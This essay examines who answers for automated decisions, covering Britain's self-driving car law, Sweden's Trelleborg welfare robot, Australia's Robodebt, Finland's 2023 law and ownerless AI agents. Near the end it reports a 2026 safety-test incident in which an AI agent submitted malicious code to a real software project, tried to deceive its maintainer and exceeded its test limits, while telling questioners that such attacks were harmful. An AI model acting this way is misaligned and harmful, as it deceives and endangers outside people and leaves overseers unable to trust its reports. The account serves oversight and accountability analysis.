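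The Cruise case shows why the Act's disclosure rules matter. Companies must give the regulator the information it needs to judge whether their cars are safe. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Each company must also nominate an individual to answer for the information it supplies, and that person can also be prosecuted. This resembles Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that someone should accept responsibility for a weapon in advance, but it is fairer because the nominee is responsible for honest disclosure, not for a crash that nobody foresaw.

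The regulator can fine a company, order it to change its conduct or require it to put things right for people it has harmed. It can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Injured people do not have to wait for the regulator to act, because under a separate 2018 law the car's insurer pays them first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act creates separate inspectors to investigate why incidents happen and help prevent more of them. They may not assign blame. The NTSB works in a similar way. Engineers have less reason to hide mistakes from investigators who aren't looking for a culprit, and the inspectors' conclusions can improve every company's cars. But the police can still investigate the same crash, so engineers who fear blame may not be reassured.

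Most of this has not yet taken effect. The government announced in 2025 that it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, and start a permit scheme for small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses in spring 2026. Until the authorisation scheme starts, no car can have an authorised entity responsible for it, and nobody in the driving seat in Britain can claim the immunity.

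## Office automation: who answers when a software robot or AI agent errs

Under Britain's Act, each self-driving car will at least have a named company that answers for it. Public offices began letting software decide people's claims years ago, often without settling who would answer for its mistakes. The best-documented failures involved software that followed simple fixed rules, so they can't be blamed on the opacity of machine learning.

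### Rules that few people can read

Anyone who reads code can follow a scripted robot's rules, but the people those rules affect usually can't. The claimant sees only a letter, and the clerk sees only a result on a screen. The programmer understands the script but may know little about welfare law and nothing about the claimant. No official weighed the claim before the robot refused it, so nobody in the office had a reason for the refusal. If the claimant asks for one, staff have to work one out from the rules and the data.

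The rules may also differ from the law they are supposed to apply. Lupita Svensson, who studies social work at Lund University, argues in AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation* that converting Swedish law into code removes much of the wide discretion it originally gave social workers over financial aid. Municipalities told her that their robots followed the social workers' own procedures, so the robots may have copied the staff's assumptions too. A programmer who turns "reasonable housing costs" into a fixed limit has made a policy decision, but a refusal letter is unlikely to mention it.

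Outsiders may not know that a robot is involved. Kaun (2020) asked all 321 Swedish public agencies whether they automated decisions. Of the 213 that replied, only 15 said they did, most often with a software robot or an automated workflow. The true number may be higher, because she found no stable definition of an automated decision, and an agency that thinks of its robot as a clerical aid could honestly answer no.

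### Trelleborg's robot

In 2017, Trelleborg in southern Sweden became the country's first municipality to let software decide claims for financial aid. New applicants still met a caseworker, but they had to reapply every month, and a robot processed the online reapplications. It compared each applicant's income and expenses with the previous month's, checked them against data from seven agencies, and approved or refused the claim. If someone's circumstances had changed a lot, it passed the case to a caseworker. According to AlgorithmWatch, the robot decided about a third of reapplications, some in less than a minute.

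The municipality said that an assigned official was formally accountable for each case. Its project leader denied that the decisions were fully automated, because an official separately judged whether each claimant was available for work. But an official who never saw a reapplication could not explain or prevent a wrong refusal.

It was also unclear whether the robot could lawfully decide anything. Municipal committees could delegate decisions to an employee, but AlgorithmWatch found that only Trelleborg and its lawyers thought they could delegate them to software. When the town of Kungsbacka introduced the same model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, partly over this question. Sweden changed the law in 2022 to let municipalities automate decisions. *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 10 per cent of municipalities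 used software robots in social assistance work by 2024.

Two people tried to find out how Trelleborg's robot worked. Simon Vinge, chief economist of a union that represents social workers, asked the municipality in June 2018. More than a year later, he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman and then received some screenshots and a flow chart. He still couldn't tell which factors led to a refusal, and argued that the GDPR entitled him to "meaningful information". The Ombudsman, who can criticise an authority but not penalise it, had not ruled by autumn 2020.

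The journalist Fredrik Ramel asked for the source code, which Trelleborg called a trade secret. In February 2020, an administrative court of appeal ruled that the code was a public record. The municipality owned the software, and the court thought that releasing it would harm nobody.

The files contained 136,000 lines of rules, some of them apparently out of use, and the unredacted names and social security numbers of about 250 people. AlgorithmWatch sketched a rough decision tree, but could not be certain how the rules worked without the data and other programs they relied on.

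The claimants lacked a usable explanation of why their claims had failed. They would have learned far more from a short list of the conditions for approval, with the figure on which their particular claim had failed, than they did from the code. The court could order disclosure, but Ramel had asked for a file, so the court could only decide whether he should have it.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an easily understood rule to recover welfare payments that the government believed people should not have received. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. If they had declared less while claiming benefits, they had to prove the calculation wrong or repay the alleged overpayment.

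Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the next six. She declared everything truthfully and owed nothing. The software would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, including the months she had no job, and treat part of her benefits as a debt. Officials had long used such mismatches with declared income as a reason to investigate, for example by asking employers for payslips, but under Robodebt the mismatch itself was treated as evidence of a debt.

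Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. He could set aside the debts in the cases before him, but he couldn't stop the scheme. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The tribunal did not publish his decisions, so other claimants had no way of knowing about them.

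In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato under the scheme. In 2021, the same court approved a class action settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. According to its judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

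In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Unlike the courts, the commission could question ministers and officials about who had known what. It named several of them, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the scheme began. It found that he had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed a new law, which he denies. A sealed chapter of the report referred people to other bodies for possible prosecution or discipline.

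Penalties were harder to impose. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it couldn't sanction those who had already left. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate the people referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

Robodebt's victims needed someone to justify the rule in law, not explain the software. They also needed a body with the power to stop the scheme when nobody could justify the rule. The royal commission named the people responsible, but only after the scheme had ended.

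### Finland's law

Finland's constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do, and anyone they wrong can seek their punishment or claim damages. Those rights are of little use if software makes the decision and no official has acted. In 2019, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax authority's automated decisions partly for this reason.

Parliament responded with legislation that took effect in May 2023. An authority may now automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment or an official has already supplied that judgment. People must write the rules in advance, based on the law. The authority must make a formal decision before it starts using a system, document how the system works and check its quality. It must also tell claimants that software decided their case, and they can have a person reconsider it.

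These duties move responsibility from the clerk, who may never see the file, to the officials who approve and supervise the rules. This makes sense because they are the ones who can prevent the mistake. If Australia had had such a law, someone would have had to formally approve the averaging rule and later defend that approval. The law might not have prevented Robodebt, since officials who disregard legal warnings could still have approved the rule, but investigators would have known whom to question first.

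The requirement that people write the rules in advance also excludes decisions by a model that has learned its own rules. A Finnish benefits office therefore can't let a language-model agent decide to refuse a claim. Private companies, and public bodies in many other countries, face no such general ban.

### Agents that nobody owns

Calvanese and colleagues distinguish automation, which carries out tasks exactly as specified, from autonomy, in which an agent chooses how to reach a goal within set limits. They warn that agents built on language models are hard to test and debug. Such agents also come to depend on one another, so before replacing one, a company must work out how the others interact with it.

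*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports what worries people who manage these risks. It draws on interviews with ten practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance.

Employees without technical training can now create agents, and some companies have thousands that nobody monitors. Nearly all the interviewees thought a company should start with an inventory of its agents, showing who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is active. They feared agents that keep giving themselves new tasks with no owner to switch them off. A company needs to know who owns an agent because otherwise nobody has the job of stopping it. A customer may not need to know, since a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot without identifying anyone responsible for it.

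Permissions are also a concern, because an agent usually runs with the access rights of the person who created it and can pass on what it finds to people who lack those rights. Suppose a manager at the benefits office, who can open every claimant's medical records, builds an agent and shares it with the post room. A junior employee there could then use it to read a diagnosis. The access log might show only the manager's name, so an investigator could easily question the wrong person.

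Elsayed and Jones propose an "agent card" that would list an agent's owner, developer, connections and degree of autonomy. It would also include evidence that the agent can reach only the data and tools its task requires.

The interviewees cared more about what an agent did, and under whose authority, than about how the model reached its decision. In the survey, 80.2 per cent of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1 per cent said the same of audit trails. Fettke and colleagues are right that unexplained decisions make it harder to assign responsibility, but a record of owners and permissions would partly settle who is responsible without any explanation of the model.

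The interviewees also valued traces of an agent's reasoning, which one described as a "gold-mine" for debugging. They may trust these traces too much, since models often omit things that influenced them. A record of which permissions were active during a task is harder to misread.

Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they suggest that such software should produce the agent cards. They thank Credo AI's experts for their insights, so some of the interviewees may have been colleagues. They do not explain how they chose the executives. The study is useful evidence of what people in this business want, but it does not show that inventories or cards reduce failures.

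### A test that reached real people

An incident in July 2026 shows how two organisations accounted for an agent's actions when the facts were unusually clear. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing agents on a cybersecurity exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer into approving it. The code was not accepted, and AISI found no resulting harm.

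AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) appeared on 4 August, a week after staff noticed the problem. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the actions came from a few connected patterns of behaviour rather than 19 separate incidents.

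AISI accepted that its own choices had partly made this possible. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It conceded that it had not reassessed these risks quickly enough as models improved. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they could appear to the agent to have no legitimate solution. But AISI did not blame these mistakes for every case, because in some runs the agent misbehaved despite having what it needed to solve the task properly.

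Anthropic, the developer, published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October. It reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the attempted deception "a severe form of dishonesty". On the same day, AISI (2026) published a second analysis, which examined how the model's failure to respect its limits had contributed to the incident. AISI, as operator, answered for the test and Anthropic answered for its model, much as Wieringa's networked account would require.

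It is less clear who could have demanded more. GitHub, which hosts the project, could enforce its terms of service, which it confirmed the agents had broken. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. The maintainer could ask questions, but no special procedure obliged AISI or Anthropic to answer, and a lawsuit would be difficult without provable harm. As a government body, AISI also answers to ministers and Parliament.

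AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident, though the two were still settling the scope. METR also has a voluntary agreement with Anthropic to review four separate incidents from the company's own testing. Such reviews are valuable, but a reviewer who depends on an invitation can't compel the organisation under review to hand over evidence. The Record reports that these disclosures have raised questions about liability and about what companies should have to reveal. The public got much information about this incident, but most of the questioning was voluntary and nobody had a clear duty to pass judgment.

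### Naming, reconstructing and correcting

With a scripted robot, somebody wrote each rule and somebody approved it, so an office that keeps records of its approvals can name both. The owner of a language-model agent can answer for choosing its goal and permissions and for deciding how much testing was enough, but never approved the particular step that caused the harm. The supplier can answer for how the model tends to behave.

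Naming either of them requires a record of who runs the agent. AISI knew which agents were its own and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but nobody could quickly identify the operator of the OpenClaw agent.

A script's decisions are also easier to reconstruct than a language-model agent's. The same version of the script, given the same data, should produce the same decision, so an investigator can repeat a refusal exactly and see which rule caused it. Trelleborg's code was hard to interpret largely because the journalists did not have the data. Rerunning a language-model agent shows how often it makes a given decision, but not for certain why it made that decision in a particular case.

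Such reruns can still be informative. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so an investigator who relied on its answers would have badly misjudged its behavior. In August, AISI could not say with certainty when the agent had understood that its actions were real, and a court might never be able to establish what the agent knew.

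The two kinds of software differ most in how an office can correct them. A programmer can repair a faulty script by changing a line, and the change applies to every later case. Because Robodebt applied the same rule to everyone, the government could also search its records for the people affected and refund them. If an AI agent misjudges only some cases, the office has no single rule to search by and may have to review every case the agent handled.

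It is also harder to tell whether a correction has worked. Suppose the benefits agent uses an old address for 2 per cent of claimants, and the office rewrites its instructions. Even if the new wording changes nothing, the next 100 test cases have a 13 per cent chance of containing no error. The office would need 149 cases without an error to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.

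Limiting what the agent may do is more reliable. AISI is tightening its controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. The benefits office could require a clerk to check the address before the agent closes a claim. This would slow the work, but Trelleborg municipality considered its robot worth having for the time it saved, even though it left two-thirds of reapplications to caseworkers.
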